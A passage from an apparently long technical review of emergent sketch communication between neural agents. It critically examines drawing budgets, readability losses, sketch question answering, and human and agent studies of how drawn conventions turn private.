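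Mihai and Hare liken their games to these contexts, and their agents also did better when every candidate belonged to a different class. But those games had ten candidates and the original had 100, so the improvement may have little to do with context. More importantly, Fan and colleagues' sketchers could see the distractors, while Mihai and Hare's sender receives only its own photograph, which doesn't show whether drawing the ears would help in that game. At most, the sender can learn from training which features are useful on average.

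### Choosing which strokes to keep

A program can also meet a budget by cutting down a full sketch. The one in *Learning Deep Sketch Abstraction* (2018) learns by trial and error which strokes it can remove while keeping the object recognisable. Ten people compared its sketches with ones that had pieces removed at random, and found the program's more attractive in 64.3% of pairs. This is weak evidence about which sketches were easier to recognise.

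In *Abstracting Sketches through Simple Primitives*, Alaniz, Mancini and colleagues (2022) present a program that replaces every stroke of a human sketch with one of seven shapes: an arc, a circle, a line, a corner, a triangle, a square or a U. The program moves, stretches and turns each shape to fit the stroke as closely as possible.

The budget limits the number of messages, which are all the same size. In an ordinary sketch, each message gives three points of a stroke, using six numbers and a label for the stroke. A simple shape also takes one message, with two numbers each for its position, size and rotation, and a label for the kind of shape. A budget of 10% allows a tenth of the sketch's messages. The table shows how often a classifier trained on uncut human sketches recognised the result from among nine kinds of object.

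| What the budget buys | 10% | 20% | 30% | Whole sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke fragments, chosen by a trained program | 26.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% | 97.2% |
| Simple shapes, in the order drawn | 67.1% | 83.7% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Simple shapes, chosen by a trained program | 77.2% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

At the tightest budget, changing the kind of piece used in a drawing mattered more than choosing among the pieces. A circle can represent a whole head, while three points of a hand-drawn stroke show only a small part of one. Choosing well still helped, raising the score by about ten points when the pieces were simple shapes.

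With the whole sketch, using simple shapes lowered the score by 5.4 points. The loss was much larger when the task was to find one particular shoe. A retrieval program had the right photograph among its top ten for 75.2% of the complete human sketches but only 56.6% of the complete simplified ones. At a 10% budget, the simplified sketches again did better, at 36.2% against 14.9%. A small vocabulary of shapes therefore suits a tight budget, but it leaves out details that a larger budget could have kept.

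It makes sense that Alaniz and colleagues call their sketches highly interpretable, since anyone can name a circle or a triangle. However, all these numbers come from programs rather than people. The classifier had never seen a sketch made of fragments, so it may have had more trouble with them than people would. The sketching program also started from drawings by people, so the likeness was already there. A sender that invented its own code could arrange circles and triangles as arbitrarily as lines.

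### When a limit helps the reader

In Kottur and colleagues' game, single symbols acquired steady meanings when the sender had only four symbols and no memory, which left it almost no spare capacity. The equivalent limit on drawings for 8,000 photographs is about one dot, which can't look like anything, and any canvas with enough lines for a boat also has room for a private code. A drawing budget therefore can't replace the perceptual loss or some other tie to appearance.

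Where such a tie exists, a budget can help if the sender uses it for recognisable shapes or for the features that separate the target from its distractors. Readers then have less to look at, and the drawing reveals less information that they don't need. A budget does harm when it is too small for the subject. Four seconds were enough for one person's drawing of a hat, but when a giraffe was drawn in the same time, the classifier in *SEA* gave the correct label almost no probability.

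It can also do harm when the reader doesn't know the alternatives. In Fan and colleagues' study, outsiders had trouble with drawings that had worked almost perfectly for the intended viewer. Someone who checks on agents by looking through their saved drawings is in the same position as those outsiders, unless the record also includes the candidates the receiver saw.

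## Accuracy, drawing complexity and readability in one system

A sender can make better use of a small drawing budget when it has information about what the receiver needs, but Mihai and Hare's sender has no way to get it. In *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the receiver request what it needs. Their system also has separate settings for readability and the amount of drawing, so they could measure both, along with accuracy, in the same agents.

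The sender sees a photograph and sketches it without seeing the question that the receiver has to answer about it, such as "What is he on top of?" The receiver sees only the sketch and picks from a list of possible answers, rather than from candidate photographs as in a referential game. Its score is the share of questions it gets right. After the first sketch, the receiver can send back boxes that mark where more detail is needed, and the sender adds to the drawing. In an earlier drawing game with several rounds, the receiver could only signal whether the sender should continue.

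The questions come from VQA v2, a public collection of photographs with questions and answers written by people. Lei and colleagues removed every question that contained a colour word, about 15% of the collection, because their sketches have no colour.

### What the number a controls

The agents train on the loss

L = L₁ + 10a × L₂

L₁ is the game loss. The receiver assigns a probability to each possible answer, and L₁ is low when the right answer's probability is near 1 and the others are near 0. L₂ is the readability term, and the interpretability weight is 10a, where a lies between 0 and 1.

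The readability term compares the sender's sketch S with a reference picture R inside CLIP:

L₂ = Σ ‖CLIPₗ(R) − CLIPₗ(S)‖² − cos( CLIP(R), CLIP(S) )

The sum over CLIP's layers works like the perceptual loss and the cosine works like the CLIPDraw loss, two losses that Mihai and Hare tested separately. Mihai and Hare compared the sketch with the photograph, but here R is a line drawing of the photograph, made by a network that Caroline Chan, Frédo Durand and Phillip Isola published in 2022. Lei and colleagues write at one point that training brings the sketch closer to the original image, but their formula brings it closer to the network's drawing. If the network leaves out a wedding ring, a sender that draws the ring gets a slightly worse score.

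The sender has an example drawing to copy for every training photograph, so it doesn't have to learn on its own how to turn a photograph into recognisable lines. Its drawings can hardly become much clearer than the examples.

The number a also determines what the sender draws from. Two networks process the photograph. One comes from Chan, Durand and Isola's drawing program, and its weights stay fixed. The other learns during the game. The sender mixes their features in the proportion

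a × geometric features + (1 − a) × task-trained features

and turns the mixture into a sketch. Lei and colleagues trained three senders:

| Sender | a | Weight on L₂ | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only ("Pragmatic") | 0 | 0 | task-trained |
| Mixed ("PraGeo") | 0.5 | 5 | half of each |
| Geometric | 1 | 10 | from the drawing program |

If the geometric sender draws more clearly than the task-only one, the reason could be the loss, the features or both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the weight on L₂ while keeping the feature mixture fixed.

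The description of the geometric sender's training also contradicts the formula. Lei and colleagues say that they trained this sender on L₂ alone and that this is equivalent to setting a to 1, but their formula then gives L₁ + 10 × L₂, which still rewards right answers. If the sender was trained without L₁, it learned only to copy and learned nothing from the questions, so its accuracy shows only how well the receiver copes with ordinary line drawings. But if training included L₁, the sender may have sacrificed some likeness to help the receiver.

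### Paying for pixels and boxes

The sender's network gives every pixel on the canvas a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a photograph with N pixels and a budget of fraction b, the sender ranks the pixels and keeps only the top b × N. The network also receives the budget as an input, so it can learn to draw differently when the budget is small.

Boxes count against the total as well. A box needs two corner points, which take four numbers, and a weight for its importance. Each of these five numbers costs as much as one pixel:

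B = Σ (pᵢ + 5hᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the number of pixels the sender marks in round i, and hᵢ is the number of boxes the receiver returns. On a 200 by 200 pixel canvas, for example, N is 40,000. Twenty boxes would use 100 units, which is a quarter of a 1% budget (400) but less than 1% of a 30% budget (12,000).

A pixel budget, like a limit on strokes, leaves plenty of room for a private code. Choosing which 3% of 40,000 pixels to mark can convey about 7,800 bits.

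### One photograph, two rounds

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a man with other people behind him. The question is "What are the people in the background doing?" The steps below follow Lei and colleagues' method, but the weights and sizes are invented.

1. The sender doesn't know the question, so it spends the first round's pixels on whatever its network ranks highest anywhere in the scene.
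2. In the receiver, a detector trained on sketches finds regions that may contain objects, and describes each with a list of features. A second network combines these with the words of the question and gives every possible answer a probability.
3. The receiver calculates how much each feature affects the probability of its leading answers. Regions with influential features get high weights, and any negative weight becomes zero. (This method, Grad-CAM, was designed to show which parts of a picture a network relies on.)
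4. It divides each region's weight by the region's area. If the man and a small group behind him both have a weight of 6, but the man fills 3,000 pixels and the group 300, the weight per pixel is 0.002 for the man and 0.02 for the group. Without this step, large regions would dominate.
5. The sender multiplies the rank value of every pixel it hasn't yet drawn by the weight at that point. A faint line in the group, with a value of 0.3, now scores 0.006, while a strong line on the man, with a value of 0.9, scores 0.0018. The sender draws the faint line first.
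6. The receiver looks at the old and new pixels together and answers again.

For this question, the boxes were on the people. When the researchers asked "What is he on top of?" about the same photograph, the boxes moved to the area beneath the man.

People can roughly follow this half of the conversation because anyone can see where a box is. The feedback is readable by design, since the researchers, not the agents, chose boxes as the format and Grad-CAM as the way to place them. The calculation finds the regions that matter most to the answers the receiver already favours. It doesn't test whether the receiver is uncertain, so the boxes don't quite show what the receiver is unsure about, although the paper's description of the task suggests they do.

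The receiver also can't request something it missed completely. Its detector works only on the first sketch, so if that sketch shows no trace of the people in the background, the detector probably won't draw a box around them. This fits Lei and colleagues' finding that feedback doesn't work when the budget is very small, because the first sketch gives the receiver too little information to make a useful request.

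### Which sender did best

When the senders could mark less than 30% of the pixels, the receiver was most accurate with the task-only sender, followed by the mixed sender and then the geometric one. Above 30%, the geometric sender caught up, and the task-only sender had a lower peak accuracy than the other two.

Lei and colleagues attribute the lower peak to overfitting, meaning that the task-only sender's drawings suited the training photographs better than new ones. The receiver's training may be another reason. Before the game began, its question-answering network was trained on VQA v2 with every photograph converted into a line drawing by Chan, Durand and Isola's program. The geometric sender copies that program, so with plenty of pixels it produces the kind of picture the receiver was trained on. A receiver without this pretraining might not answer more accurately from readable drawings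 at any budget.

A budget of 30% is also a lot of ink. In Fan and colleagues' drawing game, people covered about 5% of the canvas, though they drew single objects rather than whole scenes. Still, readable drawings seem to lose no accuracy here only when they are much denser than an ordinary sketch. At the densities people normally use, the task-only sender was more accurate.

With the same total pixel budget, the mixed sender did better when the receiver could ask for more detail in a second round, so the gain came from where the pixels went. The difference was largest at budgets between 5% and 30%. Above 30%, the first sketch already contained most of what the receiver needed. A third round added little.

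Twelve people rated the readability of sketches made from 3,000 photographs. They saw the three senders' sketches of a photograph together and scored each from 0 ("fully understand") to 1 ("can not understand"). The table also shows the CLIP distance, for which Lei and colleagues use L₂. Lower is better in both columns.

| Sender | People's rating | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 0.998 (±0.002) | 0.908 |
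| Mixed | 0.600 (±0.068) | 0.182 |
| Geometric | 0.478 (±0.108) | 0.119 |

Although the receiver had started out with ordinary line drawings, training for right answers alone produced sketches that people found almost completely incomprehensible. Starting the receiver on ordinary drawings is evidently not enough to keep the sender's sketches readable.

Lei and colleagues describe both of the other senders' sketches as interpretable. That is generous for the mixed sender's sketches, whose average rating is closer to "can not understand" than to "fully understand". Even the geometric sender's average is only about halfway between the two. The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood a sketch, and nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly. People saw an incomprehensible version next to the other two, which may have made those two look clearer than they would have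 alone.

The CLIP distance ranks the senders in the same order as people's ratings do, which Lei and colleagues take as support for using it as a measure. But three senders have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. The gaps between senders agree less well. The mixed sender is 92% of the way from the task-only sender to the geometric one by CLIP distance, but only 77% by people's ratings. CLIP also helped train the mixed and geometric senders, which gives them the same advantage as in Mihai and Hare's tests.

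The distances are also hard to interpret on their own, because the best possible score is unclear. As Lei and colleagues write the formula, a sketch identical to the reference would score −1, since the squared differences would be 0 and the cosine 1. On that scale, even the geometric sender is a long way from copying the reference exactly. But they may have added 1 when they calculated the distances, which would make the best possible score 0 and a value of 0.119 almost perfect.

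### What a trade-off curve would need

Lei and colleagues say that the mixed sender achieves the better balance between accuracy and readability. Judging that claim would require a trade-off curve, which shows the best accuracy attainable at each level of readability. Senders on the curve differ only in how they balance the two, while any sender below it could be made more accurate without becoming less readable.

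The theory of how languages name things has curves of this kind. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, start from earlier work by Noga Zaslavsky and others, in which a good naming system minimises

complexity + β × misunderstanding

Complexity is roughly the number of bits the words carry about the speaker's meaning. Misunderstanding is the difference between what the speaker has in mind and what the listener reconstructs. When β is small, the best system has a few broad words, and as β grows it makes finer distinctions. Researchers can trace the whole curve by finding the best system for every β, then see how close a real language comes to it. Studies of hundreds of languages found them consistently near the curve, though at different points along it.

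Tucker and colleagues add success at a task as a third quantity and show how it can conflict with being understood. In their example, a passenger has only two words to help an inattentive driver go straight. The best words for this task are "straight" and "veering". If the driver instead had to work out the angle of the wheel as accurately as possible, the best words would divide the circle into halves, such as "left" and "right". Those words are more informative in general but may be useless for keeping the car straight.

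*Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) gives task success, informativeness and complexity separate training weights, so researchers can change one weight while holding the others fixed. This method carries over to sketches. Informativeness, though, measures how well the listener in the system understands the speaker, and that listener may be a network trained with the speaker. A code can therefore be highly informative and still unreadable to people.

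Lei and colleagues come closest to a curve over pixel budgets, since they measured each sender's accuracy at many budgets. For readability, they report only one average rating for each of three senders. They show the mixed sender's sketches at several budgets and judge that people can still understand them when at least 10% of the pixels are marked. In a sketch at 3%, the outlines of bowls and chopsticks are still visible. Without ratings by budget, it is unclear how readable the senders' sketches were at the budgets where their accuracy differed most.

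Testing only three values of a also leaves large gaps. The interpretability weight jumps from 0 to 5, and a weight of 0.5 might make the drawings nearly as clear while losing less accuracy. In Mihai and Hare's dog experiment, a much smaller weight restored almost all of the agents' success. A proper curve would need perhaps ten weights, the same features throughout, several training runs for each weight and human tests at each budget.

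No published follow-up seems to fill these gaps. Lei and colleagues proposed larger groups of agents as the next step. Kim has since studied groups of sketching agents, but not in this question-answering game.

### Ten people in the receiver's place

Using 300 pairs of photographs and questions, Lei and colleagues also had ten people answer the questions from the sketches. People got 66% of the yes-or-no questions right, 40% of the questions about numbers and 29% of the others. The machine receiver got 70%, 26% and 38%. Lei and colleagues conclude that the sketches are decently interpretable and that their sender can work with people.

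They don't report how well the same people would have done without any sketch. Many questions about photographs are easy to guess. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" in the original version of the VQA collection, and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about things that weren't there.

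Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to reduce this problem. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers managed this for 78% of the questions. The new pairs made guessing harder, but a model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the questions alone, with no pictures, still got 44.3% of the answers right.

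In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) also had people answer questions from the original collection, given the question alone, the question with a written caption, or the question with the photograph. The next table combines all these results. The rows marked v1 come from the original collection, where guessing "yes" is more often right. Those rows and the two v2 baselines include colour questions.

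| Who answers, and from what | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (v2) | 61.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Model, question only (v2) | 67.0% | 31.6% | 27.4% |
| People, question only (v1) | 67.6% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| **People, sender's sketch** | **66.2%** | **39.7%** | **28.6%** |
| **Machine receiver, sender's sketch** | **70%** | **26%** | **38%** |
| People, caption (v1) | 79.0% | 39.7% | 44.4% |
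| Machine, complete line drawing | 74.8% | 37.0% | 40.8% |
| People, photograph (v1) | 95.8% | 83.4% | 72.7% |
| Machine, photograph | 83.4% | 47.3% | 52.4% |

On yes-or-no questions, people with a sketch did no better than a model that saw no image, and only five points better than always answering "yes". Their 66% is therefore no evidence that they could read the sketches. On other questions, they scored about one point higher than the model. Removing the colour questions probably widens that gap slightly, because colours are relatively easy to guess. In Agrawal and colleagues' results, a question-only model got 33% of "what color" questions right, compared with 24% of those beginning "what is". Roughly adjusting for this lowers the model's baseline on the other questions by one to three points.

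The exception is questions about numbers, where people beat the question-only model by eight points. This is plausible, since people could count the shapes in a sketch without being sure what they were. But if the 300 questions had the usual mix of types, only about 40 asked for a number, and even with 100, eight points would be less than two standard errors.

The model may be too demanding a baseline, since it was trained on hundreds of thousands of questions and learned which answers are common. People who saw only the questions did worse than the model on number questions and on other questions. People who had sketches scored 14 points higher than that group on number questions and seven points higher on other questions. The sketches probably helped with counting, and perhaps a little with the other questions. These figures cannot show how much the sketches helped with yes-or-no questions,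 because the v1 baseline benefits from the larger share of "yes" answers.

People and the machine score similarly when answering from the sender's sketches, but people are far better than the machine at answering these questions from photographs. Going from photographs to sketches, people's scores fall by 30, 44 and 44 points on the three kinds of question, while the machine's fall by 13, 21 and 14. A single written caption helped people about as much as the sketch did on number questions, and considerably more on the others.

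Some of the human shortfall may come from the scoring. The usual rule for these collections gives an answer full marks if at least three of ten other people used exactly the same words. Someone who answers "joyful" when the others wrote "happy" gets nothing. The machine avoids this problem because it chooses from a list of standard answers. But wording can't explain most of the gap, since people scored 73% on other questions when they saw the photograph.

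The machine's question-answering network got 54.6% right overall from complete line drawings, which Lei and colleagues treat as the upper limit for the game. Goyal and colleagues' model got 44.3% from the questions alone. Seeing a drawing therefore adds at most about ten points, so a, the pixel budget and the second round probably can't change accuracy by more than that. On number questions, the machine receiver in the ten-person test scored below the question-only model, though with so few questions this may be chance.

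Lei and colleagues also don't say which of the three senders drew the sketches shown to the ten people, how many pixels that sender could use, or whether the people could ask for more detail. If the sketches came from the geometric sender with a large budget, the test provides almost no evidence about the mixed sender that they recommend.

A better test would give each person some questions with the right sketch, some with a sketch of an unrelated photograph and some with no sketch. The paired photographs in VQA v2 allow a stricter test. In nearly every pair, the same question has a different answer for each photograph, so a person who ignores the sketches and gives the same answer twice will almost always get at least one wrong. Counting only the pairs in which both answers are right would remove most of the credit for guessing. Even with photographs, one of the better models that Goyal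 and colleagues tested got both answers right in only 17.7% of pairs.

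## Repeated use and larger groups: do drawings turn into private symbols?

When two people draw for each other repeatedly, their drawings tend to get simpler. If a sketcher has conveyed "theatre" with a stage, curtains, actors and an audience, a rougher drawing is enough the next time, because the partner remembers the first one. After several rounds, a few marks may be enough for the partner but mean nothing to anyone who missed the earlier rounds. The same could happen with agents that keep training together. People might be able to read a sender's early drawings but not its later ones, even though the task hadn't changed, and tests of the early drawings wouldn't reveal the problem.

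### From a stage to a line and two circles

Fay and Ellison (2013) give the theatre example in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*. It comes from a version of Pictionary that Simon Garrod and other psychologists used in *Foundations of representation* (2007). One player draws the items on a list without speaking or writing, and the other, who has the same list, picks the item each drawing shows. In the version Garrod describes in the lecture slides *Interaction and communication*, the list has 16 items. Some are easy to confuse, such as "theatre" and "drama", and others are hard to draw, such as "poverty". The same items come back in every round. By the sixth round, one pair's theatre had become a line and two circles.

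Sketchers apparently leave things out when a viewer's responses show that they can. Practice alone doesn't explain the change. When people in a control condition drew the same items repeatedly for an imaginary audience, their drawings became more complex. In *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, Garrod reports an experiment in which drawings passed from person to person without the usual interaction between partners. These drawings didn't become steadily simpler and more symbolic either.

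Garrod and colleagues conclude that the information moves from the drawing into the users' memory. The pair who drew the line and two circles still read them as "theatre" because they remember the stage. People who hadn't taken part had no such memory and had trouble interpreting the drawings.

### What newcomers can still work out

Fay and Ellison measured how much trouble newcomers have with drawings from an earlier study. In that study, sixteen isolated pairs played 42 rounds each. There were also four groups of eight, in which each member played six rounds with each of the other seven in turn. Fay and Ellison took drawings from round 1 and from round 37, when members of the larger groups met their last partner.

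They showed these drawings to students who had not taken part in the game, and had usable data from 78 of them. A student saw each drawing for 1.5 seconds and chose its meaning from a list of 20. The computer then gave the right answer, and the drawing reappeared until the student had identified it correctly three times in a row. The table shows the average number of viewings this took, where the minimum possible is three.

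| Drawings from | Isolated pairs | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| Round 37 | 4.34 | 3.88 |

Repeated use made the late drawings much harder to identify at first sight, whichever kind of group they came from, but the students learned even the hardest set with only one or two viewings more than the minimum. Learning was easier because each set had only 16 drawings and the same drawing returned every time. A person has much less chance to learn from a sender that draws every photograph differently.

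Late drawings from the groups of eight were easier to understand than those from pairs, although they were no more complex. One group began with several ideas for "museum", including two people looking at an exhibit and a building with a bone beside it. The bone spread through the group without the building, and by the last partner seven of the eight were drawing a simple bone. A bone doesn't look like a museum, but someone who sees "museum" on the list of possible answers has a fair chance of making the connection. Fay and Ellison think that larger groups develop better signs because they have more versions to choose from.

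Fay, Garrod and Roberts (2008), in *The fitness and functionality of culturally evolved communication systems*, also found that signs from interacting communities were easier to learn and decode, while signs from isolated pairs were not. The evidence for an effect of group size is still more limited than the number of students suggests. Once the members of a group agree, their drawings of a museum, for example, are nearly identical, so four groups provide only about four independent signs for each item.

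### Chairs drawn eight times

A drawing can become simpler without becoming arbitrary if the sketcher leaves out whatever matters least. Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2021), in *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions*, tested whether people do this. They had 69 pairs play a game in which both players saw four similar chairs. The sketcher drew one of them, and the viewer could answer as soon as they were confident. To separate the effect of a shared history from that of general practice, the researchers had each pair draw four chairs in all eight rounds and another four only in the first and last.

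Viewers picked the right chair 76% of the time in the first round, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy had risen by the last round, even though viewers answered in 5.8 seconds instead of 10.9 and sketchers used about one and a half fewer strokes.

Hawkins and colleagues then showed the drawings to 223 outsiders. Roughly half each saw one pair's drawings in the original order. The others each saw drawings from ten different pairs, still ordered from early to late. The researchers repeated the whole study with 65 new pairs and 225 new outsiders. The figures below are gains in accuracy between the first and last rounds, in percentage points.

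| Viewers | First study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Partners, chairs drawn in every round | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| Partners, chairs drawn only twice | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Outsiders who followed one pair | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Outsiders who saw ten pairs | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Outsiders who followed one pair improved as much as the partners had, although they were less accurate overall (75% compared with 88% in the first study). They couldn't influence the drawings, so they learned much of the code just by watching it develop. If the same is true of agents' drawings, a person checking them would do better to read the record from the beginning than to sample it at random.

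In the study by Hawkins and colleagues, outsiders who saw drawings from a mixture of pairs were more accurate at the end than at the start, so the late drawings could still be read. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's statement that the pairs' conventions became "increasingly opaque to outside observers". Practice may have hidden some decline, since partners also improved by 7.1 points on chairs they had drawn only once before. If practice helped the outsiders about as much, a stranger could read the last drawings roughly as well as the first. Fay and Ellison's late drawings did become harder to read, but they came from round 37, compared with round 8 in the Hawkins study, and many stood for ideas with no fixed appearance.

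The repeat study also examined what the sketchers left out. One group of people marked which part of the chair each stroke showed. Another group compared the chairs in pairs and marked the parts that differed most. As the drawings of the repeated chairs became sparser, a larger share of what remained showed the distinctive parts. For example, a sketcher might keep a folding chair's unusual legs and drop a seat that looked like all the others.

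Hawkins and colleagues let the people who matched strokes to parts see the pair's earlier drawings, because only someone who has seen the fuller versions can recognise a lone half-circle as the top of a backrest. A drawing can therefore keep the most informative part of an object and still be unreadable to a newcomer, who cannot tell which part it is.

### A receiver that can answer early

In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021) gave two neural networks similar incentives to draw less. The sender can draw from the start. One pretrained network turns the photograph into a line picture, and another, trained on human sketches, reproduces it in curved strokes. The drawings therefore start out resembling the photographs, and the experiment shows how repeated use changes them.

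The sender adds five strokes at each step, for up to seven steps. After each step, the receiver either picks a photograph or waits for more strokes. It compares the canvas with every candidate photograph and with the canvas from the previous step. If the closest match is the earlier canvas, the receiver will probably wait. The target is a different photograph from the sender's but shows the same kind of object.

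A right answer earns both agents 1 and a wrong one costs them 1, but every further step multiplies either amount by 0.85. An answer after seven steps therefore counts only 0.38 times as much as an answer after one. Suppose the receiver has a chance p of being right now and would have a chance q after one more step. Waiting for that step pays if

0.85 × (2q − 1) > 2p − 1

A receiver with 90% confidence in its guess should wait for the next five strokes only if they would raise that confidence above 97%. At 60% confidence, it should wait if they would raise it above about 62%. Below 50%, waiting is better even if the new strokes add nothing, because the delay shrinks the expected loss. The reward therefore favours short drawings when the partners communicate well and long ones when they don't.

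Qiu and colleagues trained the agents on 30 kinds of object, with ten photographs of each. They also switched off parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the communication rate and, in brackets, the average number of strokes.

| Version | Familiar photographs | New photographs of familiar kinds | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.1% (5) | 70.4% (12) | 39.4% (19) |
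| No early answers | 86.3% (35) | 67.9% (35) | 38.4% (35) |
| Sender doesn't learn | 99.6% (12) | 71.8% (19) | 45.4% (24) |
| One step only | 22.9% (5) | 14.1% (5) | 9.6% (5) |
| No early answers, sender doesn't learn | 99.5% (35) | 76.8% (35) | 48.0% (35) |

In the complete version, the drawings grew longer early in training and then shrank to about five strokes, with hardly any loss of success on familiar photographs. Much of this reduction came from the receiver, which learned to answer after about 12 strokes instead of 35 even when the sender couldn't change. When the sender could also learn, it moved the informative strokes to the front, which saved another seven.

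The sender drew rabbits mainly as long ears and giraffes mainly as a long neck. In one photograph a giraffe is lowering its head, but the trained sender still drew an exaggerated upright line. The line has become a sign for giraffes in general rather than a picture of this one, though it obviously comes from the long neck.

Agents limited to five strokes from the start mostly failed, although five strokes were enough for agents that had begun with longer drawings. Qiu and colleagues conclude that agents need experience with fuller drawings before they can abbreviate. This may apply only to their training method, since Mihai and Hare's agents learned to communicate with five straight lines without first making longer drawings.

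### Iconicity, symbolicity and semanticity

Qiu and colleagues measure three properties of the drawings.

| Property | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Iconicity | A general vision system finds the drawing similar to the photograph | The agents' success with new photographs |
| Symbolicity | Drawings of different kinds of object are easy to tell apart | How accurately a new network learns to sort them |
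| Semanticity | Related objects have similar drawings | The correlation between distances among drawings and distances among the objects' names |

To measure symbolicity, they took 300 finished drawings, ten of each kind of object, retrained the last layer of VGG16 on 70% of them, and tested it on the rest. Drawings from the complete version were the easiest to classify, even easier than the photographs. Drawings from the versions without early answers or without a learning sender were harder to classify.

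A high score means that a newcomer with labelled examples could learn the signs, which makes the measure a machine version of learnability. The score doesn't show whether the drawings are arbitrary, because a sender that drew a cross for every rabbit and a circle for every giraffe would be very easy to sort, and so would one that drew both animals well.

To measure semanticity, Qiu and colleagues represented the name of each kind of object as a list of numbers derived from how people use the word in text. If the numbers for "cow" and "horse" are close together and far from those for "burger", the drawings should be too. The correlation between word distances and drawing distances was 0.43 for the complete version, 0.36 when the sender didn't learn and 0.55 for the original 35-stroke drawings. By this measure, the original drawings preserved the relations better than the complete version did,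 although Qiu and colleagues write the opposite. Still, drawings of cows, deer, horses and camels remained close to one another after training, which would be unlikely if the signs were purely arbitrary.

None of the three measures involves a human viewer. The iconicity measure is the most relevant to people but also the most indirect. It relies on the assumption that agents can communicate about an unfamiliar photograph only if the drawing resembles it. But the receiver has learned this sender's habits, and some of those habits may carry over to new photographs.

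### Drawing more for unfamiliar objects

The agents used about 19 strokes for new kinds of object and five for familiar photographs. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the way people return to more realistic drawings when they have no agreed sign. But the sender doesn't have to recognise that the object is new. An unfamiliar drawing matches none of the candidates well, so the receiver waits and the sender adds the next five strokes.

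The longer drawings also did not fully restore what training had removed. The complete version succeeded with 39.4% of new kinds of object, compared with 45.4% when the sender kept its original way of drawing and 48.0% when that sender also used all 35 strokes. If the paper prints its standard deviations as fractions, as it seems to, the six-point difference between the first two figures is about two and a half standard errors.

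It is also unclear how far 39.4% is above chance. Qiu and colleagues put the guessing rate at 25%, but they describe a game in which the receiver sees three photographs, which would make it 33%. They may have counted waiting as a fourth option. That would help explain how the one-step version could score below 10%, because a receiver that chooses to wait after the last step never gives an answer.

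Mutual adaptation therefore has a drawback that doesn't show up on familiar material. The complete version conveyed that material almost perfectly with a seventh of the strokes, but lost some ability to convey anything else. A smaller penalty for each step or a fixed sender could guard against this, but the drawings would be longer.

### Learning with many partners

In groups of eight people, having more partners made the late drawings easier for newcomers to understand. Kim tested whether the same is true for agents. Each agent had its own sender and receiver, and trained only with members of its own group. Kim then paired senders from one group with receivers from another.

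The agents draw 20 lines, and the receiver chooses among ten pictures, one of each class. The target is a different picture of the same class as the sender's. One version uses handwritten digits and the other tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size, and stopped training a group when its members reached a fixed success rate with one another. Stopping at a fixed rate prevents larger groups from doing better with strangers just because their members play better in general.

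| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Success within the group | 95% | 60% |
| Success with strangers, groups of one | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| Success with strangers, largest groups | 89.8% (256 agents) | 46.0% (64 agents) |

In a group of one, an agent's sender and receiver play only with each other. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. When paired with strangers, these agents kept about 15% of their success above that level on digits and 11% on photographs. Agents from the largest groups kept 94% and 72%.

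For digits, strangers from different groups of 256 succeeded 89.8% of the time on average, but results varied between pairings of groups. In half of the pairings, strangers succeeded at least 97.4% of the time, so the other half must have averaged no more than about 82%. Some large groups evidently still had habits that others didn't share.

Playing with many partners discourages private codes because the quirks of individual receivers tend to cancel out. Suppose one receiver happens to read a short line in the top left corner as 7. A sender that plays only with this receiver will draw the line more often, which strengthens the habit on both sides. In a group of 256, the sender meets this receiver in only one game in 256, and the line may mislead other receivers or have no effect on them. Training therefore reinforces the features of a drawing that work for most receivers.

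This explains how a group comes to share a code, but not why separate groups arrive at similar ones. Two large groups using arbitrary symbols could each settle on a code and still not understand each other. Drawings can avoid this problem if networks that learn from the same pictures come to respond to similar shapes, because some drawings then work for nearly all of them. Kim takes the comparison with symbols from earlier research rather than training symbol-using groups in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on drawing.

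Other comparisons narrow down the cause. Making the networks more than four times larger, but keeping one sender and one receiver, didn't help them communicate with strangers. When many senders shared one receiver, or many receivers shared one sender, success with strangers rose much more slowly than in full groups. Kim suggests this is because everyone can adapt to the single agent's peculiarities. In the human groups of eight, too, everyone met several partners and both drew and guessed.

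### What a larger group costs

Kim found that the total training required grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, N, so training per agent stayed about the same. If each sender-receiver pair needed its own convention, total training should have grown much faster, because N agents form N² such pairs, counting each agent paired with itself.

A group of 256 has 65,536 possible pairs but trains for only about 256 times as long as a group of one. Each pair gets about 1/256 of the practice and still reaches the same success rate, so the agents can't be learning a separate code for each partner. Exactly how training time grows with group size is less certain, because Kim's stopping rule averages recent success over a period that also lengthens with the group, which may make the growth look more regular than it is.

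Total training still grows with the group, so a researcher who wants drawings that strangers understand has to train hundreds of agents instead of two. The perceptual loss needs only a pretrained network and one pair of agents. Kim doesn't report how well strangers would understand drawings from senders trained that way.

### Strangers of the same design

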